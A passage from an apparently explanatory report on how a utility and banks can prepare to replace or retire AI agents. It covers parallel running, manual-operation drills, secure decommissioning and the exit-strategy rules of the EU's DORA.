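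During parallel running, the old and new agents both receive the same alarms, but only the old one can change the pumps. Engineers examine every case where they disagree, without assuming that the old agent was right. Even if there is no serious disagreement in 60 nights, the true rate of serious disagreement could still plausibly be as high as one night in 20. Rare conditions, such as a closed main, may not occur in that time, so the utility should replay them from its records.

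Staff drills are the only one of these preparations that tests whether the utility can do without any agent. If each of 12 engineers manages the night pressure by hand once a quarter, the agent is off for 48 nights a year, or about one in eight. That loses a noticeable part of the savings, which is probably why operators are tempted to skip the drills. The pilots' results suggest that engineers should use the drills to choose the settings themselves and diagnose simulated faults, because typing in a number only practises the skill they are least likely to lose.

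The final step is to decommission the agent securely. The Digital Transformation Agency tells Australian public bodies to secure an agent's tools, logs, data and other resources when they retire it, and to define in advance what its memory keeps and when they will delete that information. Aldmoor should cancel every credential, remove scheduled scripts, close the network routes the agent used and get the vendor's written confirmation that it has deleted the utility's data. It should keep the action logs, because someone the agent harmed may still sue years later.

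The utility should then watch for refused attempts to use the old credentials. Three months of monitoring would reveal a forgotten monthly report but could miss a job that runs once a year. An auditor could ask for the date of the last successful connection and an explanation of every refused attempt since.

### Exit plans under EU financial rules

Article 28 of the European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) already requires banks and other financial firms to have an exit strategy for every outside computer service that supports a critical or important function. The firm must be able to leave the service without disrupting its business, breaching its legal duties or harming its service to customers. The strategy must cover both the supplier's failure and a decline in the quality of the supplier's service.

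The firm must document its exit plans, test them sufficiently and review them periodically. It must also identify alternatives and work out how to move the service and data to another supplier or bring them in-house. Article 30 requires the contract to include an adequate transition period, during which the supplier keeps providing the service while the firm moves. Article 29 requires the firm to consider before signing whether the supplier would be hard to replace. A bank using an agent to approve payments would probably have to do all this, since payments are a critical function for most banks.

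These duties match much of the preparation described for Aldmoor, and other regulators could copy them for water or electricity. But DORA does not set a maximum time for leaving a supplier or specify exactly how a firm must test its plan, so one bank may test by moving real payments to a second supplier and another only by discussing the move in a meeting. A contract's transition period is also little use if the supplier has gone bankrupt or a government has ordered it to stop immediately.

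DORA's exit rules apply to services from outside suppliers. A bank that runs an open-weight model on its own machines has no model supplier to leave, although DORA's general continuity rules still apply. A bank can also formally satisfy the exit rules by planning to replace one agent with another. The rules do not expressly require it to show that its staff could still approve payments themselves.
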